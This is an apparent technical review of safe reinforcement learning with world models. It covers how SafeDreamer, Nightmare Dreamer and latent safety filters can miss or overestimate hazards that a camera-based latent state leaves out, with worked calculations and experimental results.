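SafeDreamer keeps one world model, of the newer DreamerV3 type, and relies on planning. At each decision, its planner goes through the following steps:

1. It infers the latent state from the current image and draws 500 random sequences of 15 actions.
2. It runs each sequence through the world model and adds up the predicted costs.
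3. It scales each total to the length of an episode and compares the result with the cost limit.
4. If enough sequences pass, it ranks those by predicted reward. If too few pass, it ranks all 500 by predicted cost, lowest first.
5. It centres the next batch of random sequences on the best ones and repeats the search, six rounds in all.

The robot carries out only the first action of the final plan and then plans again from the next image.

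The third step is the cost check described earlier. With H for the number of imagined steps and L for the length of an episode, and with discounting ignored, it is

$$
\frac{L}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\hat c_t < b
$$

With H = 15, L = 1,000 and SafeDreamer's limit of 2, every unit of imagined cost counts for about 67. The cost model can also predict fractions, which one can read roughly as the chance of contact. Suppose four plans would each bring the real robot into contact with an obstacle once:

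| Imagined cost over 15 steps | Scaled to an episode | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7 | reject |
| 0.05 | 3.3 | reject |
| 0.02 | 1.3 | pass |
| 0 | 0 | pass |

The test is strict if the model predicts even a small cost, so moderate underestimates do little harm. A dangerous plan passes only if the model predicts almost no cost, which happens if the latent state no longer represents the obstacle, as can occur with small objects. SafeDreamer's robot repeats each action for four simulator steps, so L might instead mean 250 decisions. One predicted contact would then scale to about 17, still far above the limit, and a contact the model missed entirely would still scale to zero.

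Searching through many plans makes rare misses more likely to matter. If 400 of the 500 sequences cross a hazard and the model misses the contact in 1% of those, four dangerous plans pass as safe. If the shortest route to the goal runs through the hazard, these four may also have the highest predicted reward, in which case the planner will rank them first. Replanning makes misses less likely to matter. As the robot gets closer, new images give the encoder more chances to detect the obstacle, and a miss causes a collision only if it lasts until the robot can no longer avoid the obstacle.

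### Adding a price to the plan, or doing without one

A planner that adds up cost over 15 steps cannot account for danger further ahead, so Huang and colleagues built a second version that also uses the cost critic. This version ranks the plans that pass the test by predicted reward minus λ_p times the predicted long-run cost. λ_p depends on the real cost of each episode, so the penalty increases when the robot has actually hit something.

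This corrects for a penalty weight that is too low, but not for a hazard missing from the forecast. If the cost model and the cost critic both predict zero for a path, the penalty is zero at any weight. A higher weight makes the robot keep further away from the obstacles that the model does predict, but the planner cannot account for the missed one until the cost model has learned from the recorded contact.

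The third version omits planning, which is slow. It trains an actor on 15-step imagined rollouts with an augmented Lagrangian like LAMBDA's, again adjusting the Lagrange multiplier according to imagined cost. At run time, the actor chooses an action based on the latent state.

No version did best on every task. On PointButton1, where some obstacles move, the basic planner earned more reward than the actor, perhaps because it could predict where the obstacles would go. On PointPush1, the actor learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box and push quickly. The planners rarely found this method, and Huang and colleagues attribute that to the limited number and length of the plans the planners could try.

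### What lies behind the 94.3%

Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer on five camera-input tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, and ran each experiment five times. After 2 million steps, its actor version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% less safety cost.

Huang and colleagues tested LAMBDA under different conditions from those As and colleagues had used. They lowered its cost limit from 25 to 2 and had the robot repeat each action for four steps instead of two. The tasks had also changed and now included a rear camera view. Using the same limit for both agents makes the comparison fairer, but LAMBDA's settings came from experiments in which a cost of 20 was acceptable. The 94.3% therefore measures how much better SafeDreamer handles a limit near zero, and does not mean that LAMBDA exceeded its original limit.

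The percentage also doesn't isolate the effect of a better model of danger. SafeDreamer differs from LAMBDA in its world model, critics and optimisation, and it doesn't use a set of five sampled models. Any of these differences could account for part of the gain. The cause is also unclear on PointPush1, where SafeDreamer matched the reward of plain DreamerV3 at nearly zero cost. The extra camera or the newer world model could each have helped with LAMBDA's hidden-goal problem.

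The robot starts each episode in a safe place and can avoid all cost by standing still, so a low cost means little without the reward. Three further tests include both cost and reward.

| Test | Agent | Task result | Real cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing, seen from above | SafeDreamer | reward 763 | 0.04 |
| | DreamerV3 | reward 775 | 580 |
| FormulaOne, first-person view | SafeDreamer | reward 25.3 | 0.43 |
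| | DreamerV3 | reward 32.2 | 56.4 |
| MetaDrive, camera and vector input | SafeDreamer | arrived in 100% of trials | 2.2 |
| | PPO with reward shaping | arrived in 72% of trials | 14.1 |

In Car-Racing, SafeDreamer gave up under 2% of the reward to avoid cost. But cost there means skidding wheels, which depends on how hard the agent drives, so avoiding it doesn't require detecting obstacles. FormulaOne is more relevant to missed hazards because it has barriers and fences to avoid, and SafeDreamer gave up about a fifth of the reward there. In MetaDrive, the car was trained and tested on the same road, although the positions of the other vehicles varied.

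*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) independently tested SafeDreamer on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using body and distance readings instead of images, and reported less favorable results. Violations were again very low, but so was reward on many tasks. On DoggoGoal1 and AntGoal1, SafeDreamer learned nothing while some model-free agents succeeded. It failed on Ant because it needs episodes of more than 16 steps, and Ant's can end sooner.

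### Clues from the ablations

SafeDreamer's appendix contains the most direct evidence that the agent's safety depends on what its world model represents. When Huang and colleagues removed image reconstruction from the training loss on PointGoal1, reward rose more slowly and cost did not fall. On PointGoal2, they varied the size of z, the stochastic part of the latent state, and found that larger versions reduced cost further. They published both results as learning curves without a table of final values, so readers can only estimate the size of each effect by eye.

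Huang and colleagues conclude that better reconstruction may make the cost model more accurate. This fits Hafner and colleagues' finding that DreamerV3 learns mainly from reconstruction, and a latent state with more capacity has more room to represent an obstacle. But the ablations changed the whole agent and then measured the cost of its final behaviour. Without reconstruction, the encoder may have dropped the obstacles, the dynamics may have become less accurate, or the policy may have learned too slowly to start avoiding anything. Training a classifier to find obstacles in the latent states of the agents with and without reconstruction would have tested the first possibility.

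Another ablation concerns how rare unsafe states are in the recordings. At a cost of 2 per 1,000 steps, a cost model that labels every state safe is right 99.8% of the time. A safer robot also collects fewer examples of contact, which makes the imbalance worse. Huang and colleagues tried different weights for unsafe examples in the cost model's loss and found that a higher weight could help reduce cost, though the best value probably varies between environments.

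Lowering the cost limit also brought real cost closer to zero, in runs of 8 million steps on PointGoal1 and 4 million on PointGoal2. On PointGoal1 it tended to reduce reward as well.

### Measured cost, inferred model error

*Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) introduced Safe SLAC, an agent that compresses images into latent states much as LAMBDA does and learns a safety critic from them. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, Safe SLAC's cost fell to a certain level and then stopped improving. They attribute the plateau to inaccuracies in its world model, an explanation they infer from the measured cost.

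The explanation for Safe SLAC's measured plateau is an inference, and it cannot refer to imagination drift in the usual sense, because Safe SLAC trains its policy on latent states from recorded experience and never imagines a rollout. Errors in the latent states or the critic could still harm the policy. Huang and colleagues also changed Safe SLAC's cost limit from 25 to 2, its action repeat from two to four and the length of its training sequences from 10 to 15, any of which may have affected the plateau.

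Another of their baselines shows that real cost can be high without any model error. It planned 15 steps ahead in the simulator itself, so its forecasts followed the true physics, but it still struggled to stay safe on PointButton1. Huang and colleagues attributed this to the short horizon and the lack of a cost critic. The planner could also try only 150 plans per round. A collision by a planner with a learned model is therefore not proof that the model's forecast was wrong.

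A low real cost, even in an episode without contact, does not show that SafeDreamer's forecasts were right. SafeDreamer replaces the last 14 actions of each plan before they happen, so the robot may have avoided an obstacle because a later image corrected a mistaken forecast. The planner may also be so strict that it keeps the robot away from everything.

Comparing imagined cost with real cost would settle much of this, but neither the LAMBDA paper nor the SafeDreamer paper plots one against the other. The SafeDreamer paper shows video predictions in which the model sees 25 frames and then predicts 45 more from the actions alone. In some of them the robot passes an obstacle or a vase. These open-loop rollouts could have been used to measure the gap between imagined and real cost, but they appear only as pictures. The experiment would not require much new work, because SafeDreamer's code and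 over 80 trained checkpoints are public. Someone could collect plans that the planner approved near obstacles, run all 15 actions of each in the simulator and count how many plans led to contact.

### Nightmare Dreamer and other later agents

Later agents use imagined costs in new ways. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) uses a world model and safety critics to check a policy's imagined rollouts. *Nightmare Dreamer* (Oseni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to robots with camera input. Its agent has one actor that pursues reward and ignores cost, and another that minimises cost and imitates the first where it can. Before each action, the agent imagines what would happen if the reward-seeking actor stayed in control. It adds the predicted costs to the cost it infers from the current image, and if the sum exceeds a budget, the cost-minimising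 actor takes over for that step.

A missed hazard is more serious in Nightmare Dreamer than in LAMBDA. LAMBDA trains a single policy to avoid cost in general, so the policy may stay clear of a hazard even when one forecast misses it. In Nightmare Dreamer, when the predicted costs sum to zero, control stays with an actor that was never trained to avoid hazards. The safe actor is not an independent backup, because it learned from costs predicted by the same model.

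Oseni and colleagues report nearly zero cost after 1 million steps. They compared the agent with model-free methods that had 10 million steps, and they claim that it can surpass those methods with as little as a twentieth of the interaction. They tested only two robots, Point and Car, on one task, which was to move in a circle without crossing a boundary. Each step outside the boundary incurred a cost of 1. The boundary does not move, and there is no small object that the latent state could omit. They plot only real cost. They did not compare the agent with LAMBDA, SafeDreamer or any other safe agent that uses a world model, and they list that comparison, harder tasks and trials on real robots as future work.

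Two other systems extend the approach to driving and to robot arms. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) trains a DreamerV3 world model on recorded driving scenes in bird's-eye view and predicts a cost and a probability of being safe. Like Dreamer 4, it gets no corrective data from the real environment during training. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a video-generating model as the environment for training robot policies to follow written instructions. It estimates task progress from the predicted frames and collision risk from the model's latent representations.

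## Small hazards that the latent state leaves out

SafeDreamer's ablations suggested that an agent may hit obstacles because its latent state omits them. This can happen even when the camera shows the obstacle clearly, because the training loss determines which details the latent state keeps.

### The price of a 4-by-4-pixel hazard

Take a square hazard 4 pixels wide in a 64-by-64 colour image. It covers 16 of 4,096 pixels, or 0.4%. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1, that the hazard differs from the floor by 0.5 in each of the three colour channels, and that the loss adds up the squared errors. A decoder that draws plain floor in its place adds this much to the loss:

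$$
16 \times 3 \times 0.5^2 = 12
$$

Encoding the hazard avoids that error but raises the KL terms. The square fits in 61 × 61 = 3,721 places. If the prior treats all of them as equally likely and the posterior picks out the right one, the KL divergence between them is

$$
\ln 3721 \approx 8.2 \text{ nats}
$$

Only one of the two KL terms trains the encoder, and its weight is 0.1, so the penalty for encoding the hazard is about 0.82. Encoding it reduces the rest of the loss by nearly 15 times as much. On these assumptions, encoding the hazard lowers the total loss unless its contrast with the floor is below about 0.13.

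That result depends on summing the pixel errors, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* confirms that DreamerV3 does so. If it averaged them over the image's 12,288 values, encoding the hazard would reduce the error by 0.001, and no hazard of this size would be worth encoding. Hafner and colleagues write their squared error with a factor of one half, which would raise the break-even contrast to about 0.19. DreamerV3 also ignores KL values below 1 nat, but this hardly makes the hazard easier to encode, because the threshold applies to the sum over all the categorical variables, as *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) specifies. Any other surprise in the scene therefore counts toward the same 1 nat.

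The penalty for encoding a hazard's position also depends on how well the prior can predict it. A hazard that stays still adds 0.82 to the loss when it first comes into view and almost nothing afterwards, because the recurrent memory already holds its position. One that jumps to a random place in every frame adds 0.82 each time. Over ten frames, the penalty totals just over 0.82 for the still hazard and 8.2 for the jumping one.

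| Contrast with the floor | Image error saved | Price if it stays still | Price if it jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 | 0.8 | 8.2 |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 8.2 |

The faint hazard is worth encoding if it stays still, but not if it jumps or appears for only a single frame. In the single-frame case, encoding it removes 0.48 from the loss but adds 0.82. A rare hazard adds more because its appearance is also a surprise. If the prior gives a hazard a 1% chance of appearing in a frame, this adds 4.6 nats, or 0.46 after weighting. The latent state is therefore most likely to leave out brief, erratic and faint objects.

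By this calculation, the latent state should keep a hazard with a contrast of 0.5, but the calculation assumes that the networks have already learned to encode and draw it. Encoding the hazard's position does not lower the loss until the decoder can draw the hazard, and the decoder cannot learn to draw it until the encoder supplies the position. Meanwhile, larger errors dominate the training signal. An error of 0.05 across half the image adds about 15 to the loss, more than the missing hazard does. If that error is in the floor, which appears in every frame, and the hazard appears in one frame of 100, the floor adds over 100 times as much to the loss on average. The latent state probably has enough capacity, since SafeDreamer's 48 variables can hold up to 186 nats.

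### Objects that disappeared

Okada and Taniguchi (2020) named this problem "object vanishing" in *Dreaming*. In the first Dreamer agent's reconstructions, small or thin objects were missing or in the wrong place, which they attributed to the weak error signal from a few pixels. Their version of that agent's objective gives the KL term full weight, ten times its weight for DreamerV3's encoder. At full weight, the hazard above would need a contrast of at least 0.4 to be worth encoding.

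A later version, called Dreaming, has no decoder. It learns contrastively, by matching each latent state to its own image among many others. The scores below are averages over four training runs, mostly after 500,000 steps.

| Task | Dreamer | Dreaming |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a target, easy version | 947 | 905 |
| Reach a target, hard version | 8 | 868 |
| Insert a millimetre-sized connector | 169 | 629 |
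| Make a two-legged figure walk | 955 | 469 |

The two reaching tasks are the most informative pair, because Dreamer did well when the target was large enough and failed almost completely when it was small. Dreaming, which removes the decoder, scored 868 on the hard reaching task, but only 11 without the randomly cropped images it also trained on, so its success doesn't show that removing the decoder was enough. A simpler contrastive version of Dreamer scored 115. The target's disappearance was visible in the pictures, but that it contributed to the low scores is a well-supported inference.

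Dreaming's latent state instead left out the checkered floor pattern in a running task. Okada and Taniguchi found this by training a separate decoder on the finished model. The camera follows the robot, so the agent has to judge its speed from the floor. They suspect that the robot's posture alone was enough to tell the images apart, so the model had no reason to learn the floor.

An object can also stay in the picture but change into something else. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley et al., 2024) compares two world models trained on the same 100,000 frames of expert play. IRIS, an earlier model, compresses each frame into discrete tokens and predicts the next tokens. DIAMOND, the paper's own model, predicts the next image directly by removing noise. In the game Asterix, IRIS drew an enemy that turned into a reward, then back into an enemy, then a reward again, a change of only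 a few pixels. DIAMOND showed no such switches in the frames compared.

An enemy that looks like a reward is worse for an agent than one that disappears, because the agent has a reason to approach it. Alonso and colleagues did not measure how often this happened or what reward IRIS predicted when it did. They report that DIAMOND scored 3,699 on Asterix, compared with 854 for IRIS, and they attribute the difference to the world model because the two agents are otherwise similar. On Battle Zone, however, DIAMOND scored lower than IRIS, with 4,702 to 13,074.

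Its clear images did not guarantee accurate predictions either. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* froze the world models of five trained agents, including DIAMOND and DreamerV3, and let a separate policy play Pong inside each one. The ball vanished in DreamerV3's rollout, and the player's paddle vanished in DIAMOND's. New policies trained entirely inside the frozen models did badly in the real game. The policy trained in DreamerV3's model scored −20.9 (the lowest possible score is −21), compared with −5.5 for the original agent. The one trained in DIAMOND's model scored −9.6, compared with 19.7. Each model came from a single training run, but policies trained inside frozen DreamerV3 models also scored lower than the original agents in 23 of 26 Atari games.

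Those scores do not isolate the ball's effect, because other errors in the models could have caused the failures. A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating it by changing how much the ball counts in the loss.

### Making a few pixels count for more

The Pong paper adds a second image loss that covers only the ball. A segmentation program marks the ball's pixels in the recorded frames, and the second loss is the average squared error over those pixels, so a small object counts as much as a large one. For DreamerV3, the paper multiplies this average by the number of values in the image, to match the summed image loss, and then by 0.1. In the earlier example, a missing hazard would add 307 to the original loss of 12.

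The policies practised directly on the images that the frozen models generated. These are their average scores in real Pong:

| World model | Ordinary loss | Extra loss on the ball |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.2 | −13.4 |
| DIAMOND | −9.6 | −1.0 |
| TWISTER | −20.3 | −8.3 |
| Simulus | −16.8 | −5.1 |
| STORM | −21.0 | −21.0 |

The recordings and the number of training updates were the same, so the improvement is fairly direct evidence that the ball had received too little weight. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because the weight on the extra term was chosen from three options by best real score. All the policies still scored far below the maximum of 21. STORM's main fault was that its paddle did not respond properly to actions, which modelling the ball better could not fix.

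This remedy requires someone to specify in advance which objects matter. That is reasonable for a known hazard, such as a pillar, but it doesn't help the model represent an unlisted one. If the extra weight replaces the ordinary image loss, the model can represent unlisted hazards even less well. In *Segment to Focus* (2026), a model trained only on the pixels inside a mask reproduced the agent sharply but reduced everything outside the mask to a blurred texture. The mask was meant to remove distracting backgrounds, but it would also remove any hazard outside it.

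Other methods select objects before or during encoding. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) represents each chosen object separately, using a few frames in which people have marked it. *TaskSense* (2026) uses attention to filter the image before encoding, and learns which parts to attend to without marked objects. Both can keep small objects. But people may not think to mark an unusual hazard, and if a filter removes it before encoding, later parts of the model cannot recover it.

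Higher resolution makes a faint hazard more likely to be worth encoding. At 128 by 128 pixels, the same hazard covers 64 pixels, and the penalty for leaving it out rises from 12 to 48, while the penalty for encoding its position rises only from 0.82 to 0.96. But errors in reconstructing the floor also grow fourfold, and the hazard still fills only 0.4% of the image. Higher resolution helps most when the smaller image blurs the hazard into its surroundings, and it requires the encoder and decoder to process four times as many pixels.

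### Models that do not draw the image

Removing the decoder stops large backgrounds from dominating the loss, but something else then has to make the latent state informative. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, give the latent state the task of predicting the encoder's own summary of the image. They compute the correlation, C, between each predicted feature and each feature of the summary, and minimise

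$$
\mathcal{L} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \alpha \sum_{i \ne j} C_{ij}^2
$$

The first sum makes each predicted feature match its counterpart, and the second discourages different features from carrying the same information. All features are on the same scale, so a feature that depends on a few pixels can count as much as one that depends on the whole background. This may explain why the method suits small objects, but the loss cannot restore an object that the encoder's summary leaves out.

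Morihira and colleagues tested it on five control tasks in which they shrank the important objects to a few pixels. For example, they shrank a ball to a twelfth of its normal size and a reaching target to a third. Their agent clearly outscored DreamerV3 on these tasks and scored about the same on the standard versions. When they hid parts of the image to see which ones affected the policy, their agent's policy depended mostly on the target, while the other agents' policies depended on more scattered areas.

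In the same study, randomly shifting the training images hurt performance on the tasks with tiny objects. Dreaming had needed a similar method, random cropping, to find its small targets. These results are compatible because cropping can make a model ignore irrelevant detail, but it can also blur or cut off an object only a few pixels wide. A safety engineer therefore could not assume that a setting that preserved one hazard would also preserve a smaller one.

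Decoder-free training can also lose information that reconstruction would keep. *Underwater C3-JEPA* (2026), a study of an underwater salvage robot, compared a model that only predicts its next latent state with one that also reconstructs separate objects. When simple networks estimated the robot's joint angles from each model, the error was roughly half as large with the second model. The error in relative position was a quarter smaller. The second model also received guidance about the objects, so reconstruction may not account for all of the improvement.

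These models keep details that help to distinguish, predict or redraw images, and those details may or may not include an obstacle. None of the models learns which objects are dangerous. The cost signal carries that information, but the models receive it far less often than they receive images.

### Turning up the cost signal

*HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studied the same imbalance for reward. In DreamerV2, the image loss was about 100 times as large as the reward loss, because the image loss adds up thousands of pixel values and the reward loss covers a single number. Multiplying the reward loss by 10 or 100 made the agent learn much faster on robot-arm tasks. In one case, a model with the ordinary weight imagined a lever rising when the arm had not lifted it, and predicted the wrong rewards. With a weight of 100, the model correctly predicted that the lever had not moved.

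The same change could help with hazards, but Ma and colleagues did not test it with costs. They also found that removing the image loss altogether made results worse and less consistent. *Dream to Control* (2019), which introduced the first Dreamer agent, had already argued that a model needs to learn about observations when data are limited and rewards are sparse. Costs are often even sparser than rewards.

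Suppose that a robot touches a hazard in 2 of every 1,000 steps. A cost model that knows nothing about hazards can predict a 0.2% chance of contact at every step, and its average loss is then

$$
-0.002\ln 0.002 - 0.998\ln 0.998 \approx 0.014 \text{ nats}
$$

Representing hazards perfectly could reduce the loss by at most that much per step. At LAMBDA's limit of 25 contacts per 1,000 steps, the largest possible reduction is 0.117. Multiplying the cost loss by 100 makes up for a weak signal, but at the lower rate, 100,000 steps still contain only 200 contacts. The network may memorise those frames, or start to predict danger in harmless places that resemble them.

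Automatic weighting is of limited help. *HarmonyDream* gives small losses larger weights but limits the increase to keep training stable. For a cost loss of 0.014, its formula would settle at a weight of only about 8.

### When a safe scene and a dangerous one look the same to the model

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether a latent state contains a hazard. It studies latent safety filters, which are monitors that predict danger from the latent state and replace a risky action with a fallback. If a safe scene and a dangerous one have the same latent state, a filter must treat the same action identically in both, so it will either allow the action where it is dangerous or block it where it is safe.

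Their agent steers a ball through a simulated U-shaped maze with one extra block, placed at random in each episode. The block appears in the 64-by-64 images but not in the separate readings of the ball's position and speed. Each action is five pushes, and the fallback is to brake. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. The data come from 3,000 episodes of random actions, and 16.8% of the actions were hazards.

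The world model learns to predict its next latent state and to recover the actions taken. Unlike Dreamer, it does not reconstruct the image, so the result applies most directly to decoder-free models. The block fills a whole cell of the maze, so its size does not explain its absence from the latent state. It never moves and affects the ball only on contact, so encoding it would do little to reduce the training loss.

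#### Counting the overlap

Two recorded latent states are almost never exactly equal, so Mootz and colleagues group similar ones. They divide the latent states into 100 clusters and the actions into 9 groups, which makes up to 900 cells. A cell j contains $a_j$ safe transitions and $b_j$ hazards. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains at least one hazard:

$$
D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}
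$$

For example, suppose three cells contain 50, 30 and 20 safe transitions and 0, 1 and 15 hazards, respectively. A filter that accepts or refuses each cell as a whole must refuse the second and third cells to catch all 16 hazards. It then also refuses 50 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 50%. Mootz and colleagues prove that no filter of this kind can refuse fewer safe transitions without accepting a recorded hazard.

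The overlap measure depends on the size of the cells. The 96,000 training transitions average over 100 per cell, and a single hazardous transition makes all the safe ones in its cell count towards the overlap. A high overlap can therefore mean that the cells are too coarse. To check this, the researchers also rendered 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so that the same action is hazardous in one scene and safe in the other.

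#### Three places to use the safety labels

They compared three designs that use the labels at different points. The first trains a classifier on the latent state of a finished world model. The second adds a hazard-prediction term to the world model's loss. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate, much smaller encoder on the labels.

To compare the filters fairly, they set each one's threshold by conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to bound an error rate. They took one hazard from each of 598 held-out episodes and set the threshold at the 11th-lowest of these hazards' danger scores. A new hazard then has at most a 2% chance of passing the filter, if it resembles the held-out ones.

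| | Classifier on a frozen latent | Labels in the model's loss | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Scene pairs judged correctly | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards due to the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached with the planner | 39% | 32% | 72% |

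The frozen latent state retained almost no information about the block. The distance between the two scenes of a pair was about 0.00001 times the distance between unrelated scenes, compared with about 0.01 for the jointly trained state and 0.88 for the separate encoder. The filter on the frozen state rejected the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of 116. In those 116 pairs, it would have let the ball hit something.

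All three filters met the 2% limit within the margin of error, including the one that could not detect the block. Most hazards in the data involve walls, and the limit applies only to the average over all hazards. A filter can therefore meet the limit and still let through 15% of one kind of hazard. An engineer who cares about a certain obstacle would need to check the filter's error rate on that obstacle separately.

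The shares of safe actions refused are weaker evidence about the latent states. A filter that received the exact positions of the ball and block still refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than the separate encoder's filter, so some refusals must come from how well the small classifiers learned. The scene pairs are better evidence that the block's position made a difference.

#### What the separate encoder cannot do

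When the planner controlled the ball, it reached as many goals with the separate encoder's filter as with no filter. Block contacts ended 1% of the 150 episodes, compared with 11% without a filter. But wall contacts ended 6%, compared with at most 1% for the other two designs. Those designs stopped the ball before it reached most goals, which gave it fewer chances to hit a wall. The conformal limit does not formally cover these trials, because Mootz and colleagues calibrated the filters on random actions, not the planner's.

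The separate encoder does not change the imagined rollouts. The planner still works from a latent state that omits the block, so it can still propose a path through the block. The filter checks only the next action and the braking after it, so it cannot steer the agent towards a better route several steps ahead. A Dreamer-type agent would also keep training its policy on imagined futures without the block.

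Adding the labels to the world model's loss could in principle fix that, because the policy would then train with the hazard present. It barely worked here, but Mootz and colleagues tried only a weight of 1 for the label loss, in a single training run. *HarmonyDream* obtained large gains by raising the reward weight, so label-loss weights of 10 and 100 would be worth testing before anyone rules this design out.

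The separate encoder also had far more labels than a careful robot would collect. Its 96,000 training transitions include roughly 16,000 hazards. A robot that makes 2 contacts per 1,000 steps would record about 190 in the same amount of data, and the encoder has no image or dynamics loss to compensate for the missing labels. Engineers could collect more contacts in a simulator or label near misses, but an encoder trained this way can still ignore any kind of hazard that the labels do not include. It also uses the same camera image as the world model, so it cannot recover information missing from that image.

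## Hot wax and hidden rice: hazards the camera does not show

A separate encoder could recover the block in the maze experiment because the block was visible in the images. In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) designed two robot tasks around facts the camera does not capture, which no encoder can recover, and tested how latent safety filters behaved without them.

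Kim and colleagues distinguish an estimation gap from a prediction gap. In an estimation gap, the latent state does not show whether the robot is in danger now. For example, overheated wax can look much like warm wax. In a prediction gap, the latent state shows a failure after it happens but not that it is about to happen. Spilled rice is easy to see on a table, but the camera cannot show whether an opaque bottle contains rice.

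### A pan of wax on a hot plate

In the wax task, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hot plate and could move it only up or down. Kim and colleagues recorded 180 training trajectories with a colour camera and a thermal camera while a person steered the arm. They labelled the wax unsafe when its average brightness in the thermal image passed 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to about 72°C (an earlier version of the paper gives 77°C). Part of the wax has usually melted by then, so the colour image contains some evidence of overheating, but only at a late stage.

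They trained one Dreamer-type world model on colour images alone and another on both kinds of image. Inside each model they trained a latent safety filter, which learned from imagined rollouts when to intervene and what to do instead. In the trials, the robot's ordinary policy held the pan still over the plate, so only the filter could prevent overheating.

The filter with both cameras lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while the colour-only filter lifted it in only 3 of 20. The 95% confidence intervals for the lift rates, 80–100% and 4–39%, are far apart, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. On average, the colour-only filter intervened while the wax was still below the limit, but its fallback policy usually left the pan where it was.

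### When the safe action looks dangerous

A recording that neither model had trained on suggests why. Kim and colleagues gave both models the start of the recording and the actions that followed, in which the arm lifts the pan. The wax stayed safe in the recording, as the model with both cameras predicted, but the colour-only model predicted that lifting the pan would cause a violation. Training a fallback policy on the colour-only model's predictions therefore gives it little incentive to lift the pan.

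The model overestimated the danger of the one action that would have helped. This false alarm, or positive cost gap, led to unsafe behaviour. When SafeDreamer's planner overestimates cost, the robot may freeze, which is harmless in some tasks but causes the accident when the robot is over a hot plate. A tester who looked only for missed dangers would overlook this error.

Kim and colleagues reproduced the problem in a simulation where they controlled what the camera showed. A small vehicle heats up inside a hot disc, cools twice as fast outside it, and fails if its heat passes 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the colour images, the damage appears only after the vehicle leaves the disc. The researchers compare this to toast whose burnt side is hidden until someone turns it over.

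The colour images therefore show failures outside the disc but never inside it. The colour-only fallback policy learned to stop on the disc, where the vehicle overheats. When thermal images were added, the policy accelerated off the disc in time. Kim and colleagues show this in example runs without giving a success rate, but the cause is clearer than in the wax task because only the images differed.

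Missing information can make an agent overestimate or underestimate cost. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues from theory that agents without access to the hidden state underestimate future cost. But its proof uses an equation that picks the action with the highest value, which suits reward and not cost. If the policy is fixed and the probabilities of the hidden states are accurate, expected cost is the same whether one averages over the states before or after computing it. The wax model overestimated cost, at least for lifting the pan.

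### Rice in an opaque bottle

In the rice task, the robot tilts an opaque bottle that may be full or empty. More than five grains on the table count as a spill. Kim and colleagues recorded 650 trajectories with a colour camera and a touch sensor, and again trained one model on colour alone and one on both. The models, which are not RSSMs, take three recent frames and predict features of later ones. A classifier then estimates the probability of a spill from these predictions.

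A separate policy proposes 16 actions at a time. Before the robot moves, the world model predicts the resulting frames, and the filter takes the highest spill probability among them. If that probability is below a threshold, the robot carries out the first eight actions and the policy proposes new ones. Otherwise, the arm stops.

To test how well the models foresaw spills, Kim and colleagues let the policy tilt a full bottle 50 times without a filter. They then checked the spill probability that each model had assigned to the actions that caused each spill. For many of these action sequences, the colour-only model predicted a lower probability than the model with touch did. The colour-only model could recognise a spill in progress, so its classifier had learned what a spill looks like, but it lacked information about what was in the bottle.

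Higuera, Arnaud and colleagues (2026), in *Visuo-Tactile World Models*, found the same kind of ambiguity in other tasks. Two identical frames of a robot hand around a cup can lead to different futures, depending on whether the fingers grip the cup. They replayed recorded actions in a vision-only model and in one that also used touch, then compared the imagined paths of objects with the real ones. Touch reduced the error by about 33% on average across five tasks, but the improvement was statistically significant in only three. In the vision-only rollouts, objects sometimes vanished inside the hand or moved when nothing was pushing them. These comparisons measure imagination drift directly, but in object positions rather than in cost.

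### How much an image reveals about danger

Before training a filter, an engineer would want to know whether the camera shows the hazard at all. Kim and colleagues estimate this with mutual information, which measures how much an image X reduces uncertainty about the safety label Y:

$$
I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X) \;\ge\; H(Y) - H(P,Q)
$$

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. H(Y|X) is hard to compute, so the cross-entropy H(P,Q), a trained classifier's average penalty for its predicted probabilities, is used instead. No classifier can achieve a lower expected penalty than the true probabilities would, so H(Y) − H(P,Q) is a lower bound on the information the image gives about the label. Dividing this difference by H(Y) gives a score where 0 means the classifier found nothing useful and 1 means it removed all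 uncertainty.

The classifier is a linear probe, which predicts the label from a weighted sum of features from the world model's frozen encoder. Kim and colleagues train the probe on one set of recordings, adjust its confidence on another and compute the score on a third.

Plain accuracy can hide the difference between a useful probe and a useless one when failures are rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 frames are unsafe. One probe gives every frame a 10% chance of being unsafe. Another gives 40% to 200 frames, 80 of which are unsafe, and 2.5% to the other 800, 20 of which are unsafe.

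| Probe | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every frame | 90% | 0.325 nats | 0 |
| 40% or 2.5% | 90% | 0.228 nats | 0.30 |
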